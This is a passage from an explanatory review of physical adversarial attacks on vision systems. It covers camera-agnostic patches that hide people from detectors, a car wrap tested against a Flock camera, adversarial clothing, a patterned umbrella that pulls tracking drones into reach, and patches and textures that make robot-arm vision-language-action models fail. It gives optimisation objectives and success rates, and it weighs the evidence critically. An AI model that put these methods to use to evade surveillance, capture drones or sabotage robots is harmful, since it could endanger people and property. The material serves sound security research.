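In one experiment, they made faint changes to fool the classifier through one processor and ignored the other three. For the processor each change was made for, the table shows the percentage of images that received the attacker's chosen label. For the others, it shows the percentage that received any wrong label, which is easier to achieve.

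| Change made for | Myriad 2 | Mali C71 | Demosaicing and smoothing | Demosaicing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | 93.5 | 28.4 | 31.3 | 39.7 |
| Mali C71 | 34.3 | 94.4 | 14.5 | 18.7 |
| Demosaicing and smoothing | 29.8 | 18.9 | 97.3 | 94.3 |
| Demosaicing only | 25.2 | 23.3 | 40.4 | 98.2 |

With one exception, the changes lost more than half their effect on a processor they weren't made for, even though nobody had designed them to work on only one. The exception was changes made for the smoothing processor, which worked almost as well without smoothing. Changes made without smoothing often failed once it was added. A change that still works after smoothing probably relies on coarser detail, which the simpler processor also preserves.

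To make the selective changes described earlier, Phan and colleagues searched for the change δ that minimises

J(f(x + δ), u) + Σ J(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x))

Here f is the classifier fed by the chosen processor, u is the label the attacker wants, and each fᵢ is the same classifier fed by one of the other processors. The first term pushes the output of f towards u, and the rest penalise any change in the outputs of the fᵢ. Because the processors' inner workings are secret, the researchers trained neural networks to imitate them and computed gradients through the imitations. The attack's success rate on the chosen processor hardly fell, and at most 4.8 per cent of the changes fooled the classifier when it was fed by any other processor.

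This is direct evidence that an attacker can tune a change to one camera. But Phan and colleagues added these changes to the raw sensor data, and for their lens test they showed altered images on a monitor. They did not print anything. A bold printed patch can be weakened more than a change too faint to see and still work.

An attacker might also tie a printed pattern to one camera by accident. *TRAP* (2026), which describes an attack on robot-control models, corrects for printing by photographing a printed colour chart and training a small network to predict how each colour will look when printed and photographed. This fits the correction to one printer, camera and set of lighting conditions, so it may be wrong for others.

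### A contest between the patch and the camera

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to make a printed patch that works through any camera. They had photographed the same scenes with several cameras and run the detector YOLOv5 on the pictures. Its confidence hardly changed from camera to camera for people without a patch, but varied considerably for people carrying one.

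To include the camera in the search for a patch, the researchers needed a version of the image signal processor that gradients could pass through. They trained a neural network to imitate an open-source processor, using 2,270 pairs of images from before and after processing. The network also takes six settings for colour correction, tone correction and noise reduction, and changing them makes it behave like a different camera.

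The search alternates between two sides. For 20 steps, the program holds the camera settings fixed and alters the patch so that the detector misses more people. For the next 20, it holds the patch fixed and alters the settings so that the detector finds them again. In symbols, the contest is

max over P, min over Θ: L(g(x, h(P; Θ)), y)

P is the patch, Θ the six settings and h the simulated camera. The detector g receives a photograph x with the processed patch added, and L measures how far the detector's output is from the correct boxes y. Expectation over transformation, the method behind the 3D-printed turtle, optimizes a pattern's average performance. This contest instead optimizes the patch for the settings that weaken it most.

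Wei and colleagues called the result the Camera-Agnostic Patch. They had the weights of YOLOv5 and used the same trained copy to make and test the patch, so testing it with unfamiliar cameras isolates the change of camera.

### Results on two cameras and four phones

One participant carried a patch about a fifth of a person's height, and another without a patch served as a control. The researchers took 20 photographs of each patch with each device over four sessions. A photograph counted as a success only if the detector missed the carrier completely, so even a box around half the body was a failure.

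The table gives success rates in per cent. AdvPatch is the KU Leuven patch, and T-SEA is a design from 2023. The next two rows show versions of Wei and colleagues' new patch, one made without the simulated camera and the other with random camera settings instead of the contest.

| Patch | Sony α7R4 | Canon DS126231 | iPhone 15 | Redmi K20 | Huawei P50 | Samsung S22 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
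| Random noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AdvPatch | 20 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 17.5 |
| T-SEA | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| New patch, no simulated camera | 55 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 75 | 70.0 |
| New patch, random settings | 75 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 50 | 68.3 |
| Camera-Agnostic Patch | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 | 95.8 |

The gap between 17.5 and 95.8 per cent overstates how much the camera matters. The main paper does not specify which detector the earlier patches were made for, so they may have been tested on a detector, as well as cameras, that they were not designed for. AdvPatch hid only 19.7 per cent of people from YOLOv5 even when it was pasted into image files without simulated camera processing. T-SEA did better, at 44.5 per cent, but it often made the detector draw several boxes around a person instead of none.

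It is fairer to compare versions of the new patch with each other, because all of them were made for the detector that was tested. The version made without a simulated camera still hid its carrier in 70 per cent of photographs, which were taken with six devices that were not used to make the patch. Simulating cameras with random settings did not improve on this. The contest raised the average by about 26 percentage points, so most of the benefit seems to come from searching for the least favourable settings. However, Wei and colleagues tested only one patch of each kind, and running the same method again might produce a somewhat better or worse one.

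The table is weaker evidence that individual cameras differ. AdvPatch's rates of 35 per cent on the Canon and 0 per cent on the iPhone differ by only 7 photographs. If it worked equally well on all six devices, differences as large as those in its row would arise by chance about one time in eleven. For the new patch without a simulated camera, the chance is about one in three. Photographs from the same session also resemble each other, which makes chance differences even more likely.

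Image processing can evidently help a bold patch as well as harm it, so the figures from Wei and colleagues only partly support their description of the image signal processor as a natural defender that weakens attacks. With four simulated processors, AdvPatch's success on image files rose from 19.7 per cent to between 22.9 and 38.3 per cent. Some of this increase was unrelated to the pattern, because the rate for random noise also rose, from 7.3 per cent to as much as 14.9. When Wei and colleagues applied JPEG compression to photographs of the new patch without a simulated camera, success rose from 70.0 to 90.8 per cent, although such compression had made the faint changes of 2016 less effective.

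The simulated camera left out exposure time, aperture and sensor sensitivity. All six devices were consumer products, and a surveillance camera at night may capture a pattern quite differently.

### Camouflage for a whole vehicle

A patch on a person's chest works mainly from the front, but a vehicle passes cameras at many angles. Designers of vehicle camouflage therefore optimise the pattern on a 3D model seen from many positions, as Athalye and colleagues did for the turtle. In *PhyCamo*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also make a network's internal description of the picture less like that of the original scene and more like that of an empty road. They report a success rate about 1.26 times that of earlier methods. Their simulation varies distance and brightness, but not the camera's own processing. They note that vehicle camouflage is usually designed for one detector and loses much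 of its effect on others.

### The wrapped Toyota and the Flock camera

In August 2026, several news sites reported that a patterned car wrap had defeated a camera made by Flock Safety. The company has sold more than 120,000 automated licence plate readers to about 6,000 American police departments, according to Mother Jones' *Flock execs are taking credit for catching bad cops now* (2026). Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* reports Flock's claim that the system can also identify a vehicle by its make, colour, damage, roof rack and other visible details.

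The pattern came from Bill Swearingen, a security researcher in Kansas City who runs the noRecognition project. He and the YouTube channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in it, leaving the number plate uncovered, and drove the car past a live Flock camera at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. Cluley (2026) wrote in *An "invisible" car?* that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing. Swearingen said the test had proved the pattern effective, though the wheels had been a challenge.

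That was one public test on one camera. The Czech report *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* (Centrum.cz) noted that nobody had published raw logs, a complete video or an independent audit.

Donut Media's video appeared around the start of September and made the result look weaker. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera identified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with over 90 per cent confidence. Swearingen said the camera saves a photograph only if its confidence is at least 75 per cent. It still detected the car when the bodywork was wrapped, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team covered the windows too, which blocked the driver's view.

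Covering the windows may have mattered more than the printed pattern, because windows help make a car look like a car. Testing the same car covered in plain vinyl, windows included, would have helped separate the two effects, but the reports mention no such control. They also don't give the number of passes or a success rate.

The team's access to the camera is also unclear. If they could read its confidence score and add more covering until the score fell, they had a form of query access. The final result would then be weak evidence of how well wrapping a car works for a driver who can't see the score.

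### Thirty-one million digital tests

Swearingen's broader claims are based on tests done on a computer. TechSpot describes a program that generates a pattern, tests it against detection software and adjusts it if the software still detects the object. Swearingen said that after about 31 million tests, the program had produced patterns that defeated all 11 open-source detection algorithms tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock.

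The claim about 11 models shows that each model has a weakness, which is a much easier result to get with unlimited queries. It does not show that one pattern beats all 11, or that a pattern works on a model it has never been tried on. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* that beating any single model was a solved problem, but that the search continued for one pattern that works on many at once.

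The 11 models may also have little to do with detecting cars. *DarkCogswell* (2026), a hamradio.my blog summary of the project's research, lists five person detectors, four face detectors and two face-recognition networks. One of the person detectors reportedly came from the firmware of a commercial surveillance camera whose maker the blog does not name. Attacks on that model would be white-box. None of the accounts shows that Swearingen had the vehicle detector from a Flock camera.

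The Blaze's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026) describes a camera teardown from a joint investigation by Wired and 404 Media. It reports that the camera takes roughly 28 to 100 photographs at different exposures when something moves into view. The camera's software looks for vehicles, people, bicycles and number plates, and Flock's servers then identify the plate number and car model. Different exposures change how bright and saturated a wrap's pattern looks. If a single detection is enough, the pattern has to work in every photograph, and the software can also detect an uncovered plate.

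Flock does not appear to have commented publicly on the wrap. Mother Jones reported that for part of August, Flock's press office answered journalists with an automatic message saying the media team was taking a break. The company responded to the teardown only by calling the removal of its cameras illegal and saying that nobody had reported the findings through its disclosure programme.

### Clothing on sale

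Swearingen's project sells clothing, and the car was only a demonstration. By August, a crowdfunding campaign for T-shirts, sweatshirts and neck gaiters, each with its own pattern, had raised more than $40,000 against a goal of $5,000. In June, Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026) still described validating the printed fabric against physical cameras as a goal.

In the hamradio.my summary, patterns covering a whole garment had the best digital results. They hid the wearer from the detector taken from camera firmware in 148 of 240 tests (61.7 per cent) and from YOLOv5 in 90 per cent. The blog says the project also tests a solid black garment of the same size, to separate the pattern's effect from that of covering the body. That is a sound control, but a simulated garment doesn't fold or stretch like real cloth, and no real camera processes the image.

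Other sellers provide even less evidence. In The Record's *Facial recognition's latest foe*, the designer of a line of Italian knitwear says it works against YOLO around 60 per cent of the time, with no details of the test. Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that such clothing is mostly security theatre and sees no reason to trust it without serious testing.

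## An umbrella that draws in tracking drones, 2026

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes a patterned umbrella that draws in a tracking drone, whereas patterned clothing and car wraps are meant to hide people and cars from cameras. The person being followed opens the umbrella and points it at the drone, which keeps following but flies close enough for the person to catch it with a net or knock it down. The team, at the University of California, Irvine, includes Ningfei Wang and Alfred Chen from the four-car tests, and presented the work at a security conference in February 2026.

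### How a tracking drone keeps its distance

Many consumer drones can follow a person by camera. The user marks the person on a screen, and the software saves that part of the picture as a template. A neural network called a single-object tracker then searches each later frame for the best match. It proposes several boxes, each with a confidence score, and the drone uses the box with the highest score.

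A control program then steers by that box. It turns the drone or shifts it sideways, up or down to keep the box in the centre of the picture, and flies forwards or backwards to keep the box at its starting size. The size of the box stands in for distance, because an object's apparent size falls as one over its distance. For a simple camera,

p = f · s / d

Here s is the person's real height, d the distance, f the focal length in pixels and p the person's height in the picture. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall appears 170 pixels high at 10 metres and 340 pixels high at 5 metres.

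Suppose a drone starts following at 10 metres, so it tries to hold the box at 170 pixels. If the tracker starts reporting boxes at half their true height, the drone receives a box of 85 pixels, as if the person had walked away to 20 metres, and it flies forward. At 5 metres the person is 340 pixels high, the tracker reports 170, and the drone stops. In general, if the reported height is r times the true height and the starting distance is d₀, the drone comes to rest at

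d = r · d₀

The umbrella changes this calculation slightly, because the box now lies on the umbrella instead of the person. Xie and colleagues multiply the result by λ, the size of the umbrella divided by the size of the person, and redefine r as the box's share of the umbrella. For an umbrella 1.2 metres across and a person 1.7 metres tall, λ is about 0.7. Even a box around the whole umbrella would bring the drone in from 10 metres to about 7, so a test with an ordinary umbrella is an important control.

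The formula works only if r is a ratio of lengths, but Xie and colleagues also define r as a ratio of areas and use that version to score their digital tests. Halving the area of a box reduces its height to about 71 per cent of the original, which would bring a drone from 10 metres to 7.1, not 5. Their digital scores therefore correspond to less movement than the formula gives.

### A box that has to keep shrinking

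If the error stays constant, the drone stops at a distance of r · d₀, where the box is the right size again. To draw the drone closer, the pattern must make the box an ever smaller share of the target. Leaving λ aside, a drone that began at 10 metres keeps approaching only while r is below d/d₀, which is 0.5 at 5 metres, 0.2 at 2 metres and 0.05 at half a metre.

Xie and colleagues built this requirement into their search for a pattern, using a method they called progressive distance-pulling. They filmed people opening umbrellas in front of a drone and estimated the distance in each frame from apparent size. A program then simulated the drone's approach by reducing the distance in steps, enlarging the picture to match and drawing the patterned umbrella as the camera would see it at each distance. At each step, the program set a smaller target box in the middle of the umbrella and adjusted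 the pattern to move the tracker's boxes towards that target.

The program also raised the tracker's confidence, because a drone may ignore a result with a low score. It averaged over random changes in viewing angle, rotation, brightness and colour, as in expectation over transformation.

This produced a cascading pattern: as the camera gets closer, it resolves more detail and the tracker settles on a smaller part of the umbrella. When the researchers left out the simulated approach, the search for one tracker produced a figure resembling a small standing person. The tracker locked onto that figure from every distance, so its box always covered roughly the same share of the umbrella.

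### Tests with the tracker's weights

The researchers made patterns for four public trackers: MixFormer, a transformer, and three versions of SiamRPN, a convolutional design. They first inserted the patterns digitally into videos. A frame counted as a success if the tracker's box lay inside the umbrella, was small enough and had a high enough confidence score. They averaged the success rate over a range of thresholds from lenient to strict. Patterns made with progressive distance-pulling scored 53.6 per cent on average, compared with 33.9 per cent for those made without it. When both the person and the place were new, the progressive patterns scored 34.0 per cent.

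For the physical tests, they had the patterns printed on umbrellas and built a drone that ran the trackers on board. An operator carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, for safety and to make distances easier to measure. The operator started from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres and walked until the tracker's box had returned to its starting size.

The researchers measured success at three distances. Nine metres is within range of a net gun, 6 metres is within range of a known attack that projects light into a drone's cameras, and at half a metre the holder can hit the drone with the umbrella. Every pattern brought the drone within 9 metres on every run, and all but one brought it within 6 metres on every run. But some runs began inside those limits, so these results are weak evidence that the patterns drew the drone in.

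The half-metre results are more informative. The two progressive patterns tested this way, for MixFormer and one SiamRPN tracker, each succeeded in all seven runs, while the four patterns made without the simulated approach never succeeded. This is good evidence that the box must keep shrinking, as the formula predicts, but weaker evidence about flight, because a carried drone has no momentum and cannot brake for an obstacle. The tests also used the same person and location as the videos from which the patterns were made.

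### What carried over to other trackers

The progressive patterns transferred poorly to trackers they were not made for, scoring 4.0 per cent on average in the digital test, compared with 13.1 per cent for the patterns made without the simulated approach. In the 2016 experiments with Inception networks, too, the method that worked best on the model it targeted transferred worst.

The pattern made using MixFormer, which resembled a standing person, transferred best, at 18.2 per cent. Xie and colleagues suggest that the resemblance helped. Trackers with different fine-grained weaknesses may still all match a template of a person to a picture of a person.

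If so, an attacker might do as well with an ordinary photograph. The researchers tested this as a baseline by placing a small picture of the tracked person on the simulated umbrella. It scored 36.0 per cent on average across the four trackers, and 27.3 per cent in a location other than the one where the picture was taken. Both scores are higher than the best transferred pattern's 18.2 per cent, though the comparison slightly favours the photograph because the researchers used the trackers to choose its size. The photograph's score fell to 12.6 per cent with a different person in a different place, but people who print their own picture would only have the difference in place to contend with.

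### Three drones on sale

Xie and colleagues then bought three consumer drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, and flew each ten times without access to its tracking model. An observer walked alongside the drone and used markers on the ground to estimate the distance, which the researchers combined with the drone's altitude. The table gives the number of flights that reached each distance with the standing-figure umbrella.

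| | DJI Mini 4 Pro | DJI Neo | HoverAir X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting distance | 12 m | about 2 m | about 2 m |
| Within 9 m | 6 of 10 | started closer | started closer |
| Within 6 m | 3 of 10 | started closer | started closer |
| Within 0.5 m | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

In demonstrations, the researchers caught the Mini 4 Pro with a net gun and knocked down the HoverAir with the umbrella. Ten flights give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 26 to 88 per cent, and eight with a true rate of about 44 to 97 per cent.

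Covering the body was probably not enough by itself to draw the drones in. None of the three drones reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten tests. The umbrellas designed using the SiamRPN trackers also failed, although one had a similar mix of light and dark pixels to the successful design. A recording of the DJI controller's screen shows the tracking box shrinking onto a small part of the pattern, which confirms that the drone approached for the expected reason. Few of the tests on production cars showed the error so directly. The researchers did not report testing the drones with an umbrella that carried a plain photograph of a person, so it is unclear how much the optimisation added.

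The conference poster by Xie and colleagues (2026) gives readings from one attack on the Mini 4 Pro. Between the first and last readings, the drone moved 6 metres horizontally and descended from 7.3 to 5.3 metres. Its horizontal speed rose from 0.8 to 5 metres per second.

Xie and colleagues suspect that the two smaller drones chased the shrunken box at high speed and crashed because they lack checks on the tracker's state that the Mini 4 Pro may have. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, adds that the original HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensors. The starting distances may matter just as much. Ignoring λ, a box at a quarter of its true height is enough to bring a drone from 2 metres to half a metre. From 12 metres, the box would have to shrink to about a twenty-fourth of its true height, and a pattern with one fixed figure is unlikely to shrink it that much.

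Only one umbrella design fooled the commercial drones, and it did not use progressive distance-pulling, the method for drawing a drone all the way in. UC Irvine's announcement (2026) describes this method as part of the attack but does not distinguish it from what was tested on the commercial drones. The tests therefore show that some commercial drones have the weakness, but not that progressive distance-pulling works on them.

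The team made the successful umbrella without any access to the drones' models, but an attacker would still need to know which umbrella to bring. An attacker could have chosen correctly using the tests between public trackers, because the design that transferred best was the one that fooled the drones. Only one design succeeded, so that could be a coincidence.

### Posters that misled a drone's tracker in 2019

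*Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2019) describes posters that drew a tracker's box away from a person walking past. The posters targeted GOTURN, a tracker that searches only an area twice as wide and twice as high as its previous box. When the person passes the poster, part of the pattern enters this area and the tracker may lock onto it.

Wiyatno and Xu had the tracker's weights and made the patterns entirely in simulated scenes. For the physical tests, they displayed the patterns on a 50-inch television indoors and filmed with a Parrot Bebop 2 drone. They also corrected the camera's colours for the lighting, to show the attack under the best conditions.

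The tracker locked strongly onto the pattern in 57 of 80 runs with the drone stationary, but in only 6 of 18 runs when the tracker's output steered the drone. The drone often kept moving after its tracker had switched to the poster, and this momentum brought the tracker back to the person. Wiyatno and Xu also blamed motion blur, uneven light and reflections, which their simulation had left out. The two sets of runs may have included different mixes of patterns, so the drop is only a rough measure of the effect of movement.

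The drone's movement weakened the 2019 attack but can strengthen the umbrella's effect. A poster stays on the wall while the person walks on in view, so the tracker can find them again. The umbrella moves with its holder and covers much of the body, and the camera captures the pattern in more detail as the drone approaches. Xie and colleagues noticed that crouching to hide the whole body seemed to help, though they gave no figures.

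In the earlier work's simulations, patterns designed to shrink the box misled GOTURN most, a hint that this approach would be effective. Patterns designed to enlarge the box were weaker because the person stayed inside it and the tracker could recover.

### How feedback enlarges a small error

Feedback normally makes a machine more accurate. If a gust pushes a drone back, the box around its target gets smaller and the drone flies forward to make up the distance. But when the box is the control program's only measure of distance, the program can't detect a false reading, so it moves the drone anyway.

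Suppose the tracker reports 80 per cent of the person's true height at 10 metres, so the drone moves in to 8 metres. There the camera can resolve more of the pattern, the reported share falls to 60 per cent, and the drone moves in to 6. If the share falls to 40 per cent at 6 metres and 20 per cent at 4, the drone ends up 2 metres away. An initial error of 20 per cent has led it to move 8 metres closer, in steps of 2 metres.

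A similar loop can operate inside the tracker. The trackers that Xie and colleagues attacked set the search area in the next frame based on the size of the last box, so a smaller box narrows the search and can exclude other people or the rest of the scene. In a digital test, the box stayed on the umbrella while another person walked close by.

The error has to last, however. At 5 metres per second and 30 frames per second, a drone moves only 17 centimetres between frames, so one false box makes little difference. If the tracker finds the person again, the box becomes larger than it should be and the drone ought to back away. The attacker only has to keep the error going until the drone comes within reach.

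Spatial memorization protects a sign-reading car from hiding attacks once it has detected the sign, but the drone has no such protection. Even after several minutes of correct tracking, a drone with this kind of control recalculates the distance from each new box. The drone does store the initial box size, but this helps the attacker, because the person appears to have moved away when the false box is compared with it.

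### Whether people would notice

Xie and colleagues surveyed 200 people in the United States, first showing them a video of a crowd in which one person held an umbrella although it was not raining. Of the respondents, 116 did not notice the umbrella, 65 noticed it but paid little attention, and 19 paid it special attention. In answer to a separate question, 158 said that using an umbrella on a dry day was not abnormal.

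The participants then compared the attack umbrella with eight ordinary commercial ones. About 13 per cent chose it as the most eye-catching, which tied it for third place. Ten people, or 5 per cent, found it the most suspicious, although the paper's main text gives 5.9 per cent. Only three thought someone might use it for something illegal.

These survey answers suggest that the pattern could pass for an unusual design. They are weaker evidence that the attack itself would go unnoticed, since someone may be crouching behind the umbrella and aiming it at a drone. The holder has to aim because, in digital tests, the effect held up well when the umbrella pointed up to about 10 degrees away from the camera but had weakened considerably by 30 degrees. The survey also did not include drone operators, who would watch the video more attentively than a passer-by would watch the umbrella.

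### Stalking victims, police and the manufacturers

Xie and colleagues point out that people other than criminals could use the umbrella. Someone being followed by a stalker's drone could use it to capture the drone and perhaps identify the pilot from its flight logs. A suspect could also use it to capture a police drone.

The evidence for either use is limited. A stalking victim would have to notice the drone, carry an umbrella that works on that model and draw it towards themselves. This could be dangerous, since some of the tests on commercial drones ended in high-speed collisions. The researchers designed the attack for distances up to 20 metres, the usual limit for consumer drones following a person. Police drones may follow from much farther away, and the researchers mention one with a zoom lens that can track a vehicle from 4.8 kilometres. Some umbrellas still affected public trackers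 at 30 to 40 metres, but the team did not test a police or border drone. Shaoyuan Xie, the lead author, nevertheless told UC Irvine that the use of autonomous drones in public or for critical security and police work "should be reconsidered".

The team reported the weakness to DJI and HoverAir before publishing. According to *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026), an article on Military.com, DJI confirmed receiving the findings but declined to comment on the uses described, saying its products are not for military purposes. DJI did not say in its published reply whether it would change the tracking software. The article quotes no response from HoverAir.

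## Altered objects and tablecloths in front of robot arms, 2025–2026

In a tracking drone, a neural network finds the target and a separate program does the steering. Many newer robot arms instead use a single vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and directly outputs the arm's movements. Between November 2025 and November 2026, several research groups reported that a patch, a repainted bowl or a patterned tablecloth can make these models fail at simple tasks. Nearly all of the evidence comes from simulation.

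### From a picture and an instruction to a movement

*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the open-source model OpenVLA as a chain of four parts. An image encoder divides the picture into small squares and converts each one into features, which are lists of numbers representing what the square contains. A projector converts the features into the format the language model uses for words. The language model processes them together with an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate". An action head converts the result into seven numbers that set how far the arm's hand moves and turns and whether it opens or closes.

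After the arm makes this small movement, the camera takes another picture and the model runs again. Even a simple task requires hundreds of pictures. An altered object that stays in view can therefore mislead the arm many times, but the arm also has many chances to correct itself.

Models differ in how they produce movements and in what inputs they use. OpenVLA generates the seven numbers one at a time, each from a fixed set of values, much as a language model generates words. π0 and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, start with random numbers and refine them over several passes into a short sequence of movements. OpenVLA uses one fixed camera facing the workspace, while π0.5 also uses a camera on the arm's wrist and readings of the arm's position.

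Despite these differences, many of the models start from the same image encoders, because recordings of robots at work are scarce. BridgeData V2, a large collection, contains 60,096 such recordings, far fewer than the ordinary pictures on the web. Developers therefore usually take an encoder already trained on ordinary pictures and build the robot model around it. OpenVLA combines two such encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. π0 and π0.5 also use SigLIP, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *RefCloth*, a study of patterned tablecloths.

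Two models with related encoders may convert an image into similar features even if they output movements in different formats. An attacker can therefore use a feature-space objective, optimizing a pattern to change the surrogate's features instead of its final output. The attacker then doesn't need to know the target's movement format.

### One patch made on one model

Lu and colleagues' attack, UPA-RFAS, is built on this idea. The researchers had the weights of OpenVLA and wanted a single patch that would also work on other models. They assumed that the target's features are roughly a linear function of the surrogate's:

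fₜ(x) = fₛ(x) · A + e(x)

Here fₛ(x) and fₜ(x) are the features that the surrogate and the target compute for a picture x, A is a fixed matrix, and e(x) is the error left after applying the matrix. They also assumed that adding a patch changes e(x) by at most r.

Let Δz be the change in the surrogate's features when the patch appears, and Δg the change in the target's. Subtracting the equation for the clean picture from the one for the patched picture gives Δg = Δz · A + Δe, where Δe is the change in e(x). The matrix may shrink Δz, but by no more than a factor σ, its smallest singular value. The unexplained part can cancel at most r. Therefore

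‖Δg‖ ≥ σ · ‖Δz‖ − r

Suppose a patch moves the surrogate's features by 10 units, σ is 0.5 and r is 2. The target's features must then move by at least 3 units. If σ is only 0.1, the lower limit is −1, which is uninformative because a distance can't be negative.

Lu and colleagues tested the assumption by fitting a linear map from one model's features to the other's. The map explained about 65 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.654), and the most strongly shared directions matched almost perfectly. This is good evidence that the two models represent images in partly similar ways.

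It is much weaker evidence for the lower limit, because R² measures average fit, whereas the limit depends on the direction that the matrix shrinks most and on the largest change in the unexplained part. Lu and colleagues give no values for σ or r. If the models share only some directions, σ could be close to zero. Even a large change in features may not change the arm's movement. The inequality is a reason to think the method might work, but it can't be used to predict how well.

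One of the objective's two main terms increases the total distance between the features of the clean and patched pictures. The other, a contrastive term, compares the angles between feature lists to make each patched picture less similar to its own clean version. During the search, Lu and colleagues also added faint noise that works against the patch, much like the simulated camera settings in Wei and colleagues' contest. Further terms draw the language model's attention to the patch and make the patch's features resemble words such as "open" or "left".

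The feature terms accounted for most of the patch's effect. In one transfer test, the arm completed 61.5 per cent of tasks with the full method's patch in view. When the researchers left out both feature terms, it completed 85.75 per cent. Leaving out any one of the other additions raised success only to between 62.25 and 63.5 per cent. Each average comes from 400 runs, so these smaller increases could be due to chance.

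### Close relatives and a more distant model

Lu and colleagues tested transfer in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. They ran each task ten times. Their two surrogates were versions of OpenVLA, one trained on simulated tasks and the other on recordings of real robots. They label results from the second surrogate "physical", but those tests were also simulated, with the patch pasted into the camera picture.

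The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that other researchers had retrained with an improved method.

| Target | No patch | Patch from simulation-trained surrogate | Patch from surrogate trained on real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.25 | 5.75 | 40.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a separate model for each suite | 97.00 | 43.50 | 61.50 |
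| π0 | 92.00 | 86.00 | 83.50 |

The patch almost completely disabled one close relative of the surrogate but had little effect on π0, so sharing an encoder with the surrogate was not enough for strong transfer.

Even the small drop on π0, from 92 to 86 per cent, may not be due to the patch's pattern. When Lu and colleagues put a patch of random noise in front of OpenVLA itself, success fell by nearly as much, from 76.5 to 71.7 per cent. They report no random-patch results for the transfer tests. The large drops on OpenVLA-OFT are harder to explain by the mere presence of a patch, because several rival patches of the same kind did much less damage.

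Larger patches also lowered the success rate more. Against the separate OpenVLA-OFT models, success was 79.75 per cent with a patch covering 3 per cent of the picture and 20.75 per cent with one covering 10 per cent. The researchers placed the patches where they didn't cover objects in the scene, but they didn't test a random patch of each size, which would have shown how much of this trend came from the pattern.

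### Repainted bowls and plates

*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed the surface colours of the objects a robot arm handles, rather than pasting a patch into the camera picture. A pasted patch doesn't turn or change shape as a real object does when the arm picks it up.

The LIBERO simulator can't compute how a change in an object's colour would affect the picture's pixels and then the arm's movement. Chen and colleagues therefore used the simulator to run the scene and drew the altered object in a second program that can. They matched the object's position, camera angle and lighting to the simulator's and pasted it into the scene. With ordinary colours, this substitution raised the failure rate by at most 1.2 percentage points, so the drawing method itself caused few extra failures.

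The search also gave more weight to critical moments, which Chen and colleagues identified as frames where an image encoder's features changed rapidly from one frame to the next. In one example, the grasp received a weight of 0.90 and the start of the movement 0.20. This weighting raised OpenVLA's failure rate to 88.1 per cent, from 82.1 per cent when every frame counted equally.

When the attacker had the target model's weights, the altered objects raised average failure rates in simulation from 24.1 to 88.1 per cent on OpenVLA and from 2.8 to 69.3 per cent on π0.5. Random noise on the same objects raised them only to 31.1 and 7.4 per cent. Plain red, green, yellow or blue objects also had little effect, so an unfamiliar colour alone does not explain the failures.

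The attacks again transferred best between related models. Objects made using OpenVLA caused OpenVLA-OFT to fail on 61.5 to 70.6 per cent of tasks, depending on the suite, compared with 34.5 to 44.1 per cent for π0 and 27.8 to 36.5 per cent for π0.5.

Chen and colleagues had made separate textures for individual tasks. In *UniTexture*, Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026) looked for one texture that would make the arm move upwards in all ten tasks in a suite, whatever the instruction. Across two models, two suites and two objects (a plate and a bowl), the arm's average success rate fell from 90.0 to 48.4 per cent. These tests, too, were in simulation and used the target model's gradients.

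In the control tests, the two models reacted very differently to an unusual object. The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, across the two objects and two suites. For the second column of figures, the researchers redrew the object in its original colours to check the effect of the drawing program alone.

| Model | Unaltered scene | Original colours, redrawn | Random noise | Optimised texture |
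|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 82.0 | 78.0 | 65.5 | 41.3 |
| π0.5 | 98.0 | 97.5 | 96.8 | 55.5 |

Redrawing the object and covering it in noise account for about 40 per cent of the total drop for OpenVLA and about 3 per cent for π0.5.

Making an arm fail is also easier than controlling it. In OpenVLA's worst case, the patterned bowl cut success to 25 per cent but shifted the arm slightly downwards on average, when the researchers wanted it to move upwards. They had more control over π0.5, whose commands shifted upwards in 61 per cent of steps with the patterned plate, compared with 44 per cent for noise.

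The direction of the push also affected how much harm the texture did. π0.5 completed 33 per cent of tasks with a plate designed to push it upwards, and 91 per cent with one designed to push it downwards. Dai and colleagues point out that an arm usually has to move down to reach an object, so a downward push often matches the movement it would make anyway.

Textures transferred between these two models in only one direction. With textures made on π0.5, OpenVLA completed 26 to 61 per cent of tasks, so they were nearly as effective as textures made on OpenVLA itself. π0.5 still completed 92 to 97 per cent of tasks with textures made on OpenVLA, about the same as with noise. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenVLA's general sensitivity to how objects look. If they are right, the transfer to OpenVLA is stronger evidence that OpenVLA is fragile than that the two models share a weakness.

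This conflicts with the *Tex3D* results, in which objects made using OpenVLA caused π0.5 to fail about a third of the time. *Tex3D* uses a separate texture for each task and aims for any kind of failure, while *UniTexture* uses one texture for ten tasks and aims for a particular movement. Either difference might explain the conflict, but nobody has tested them separately.

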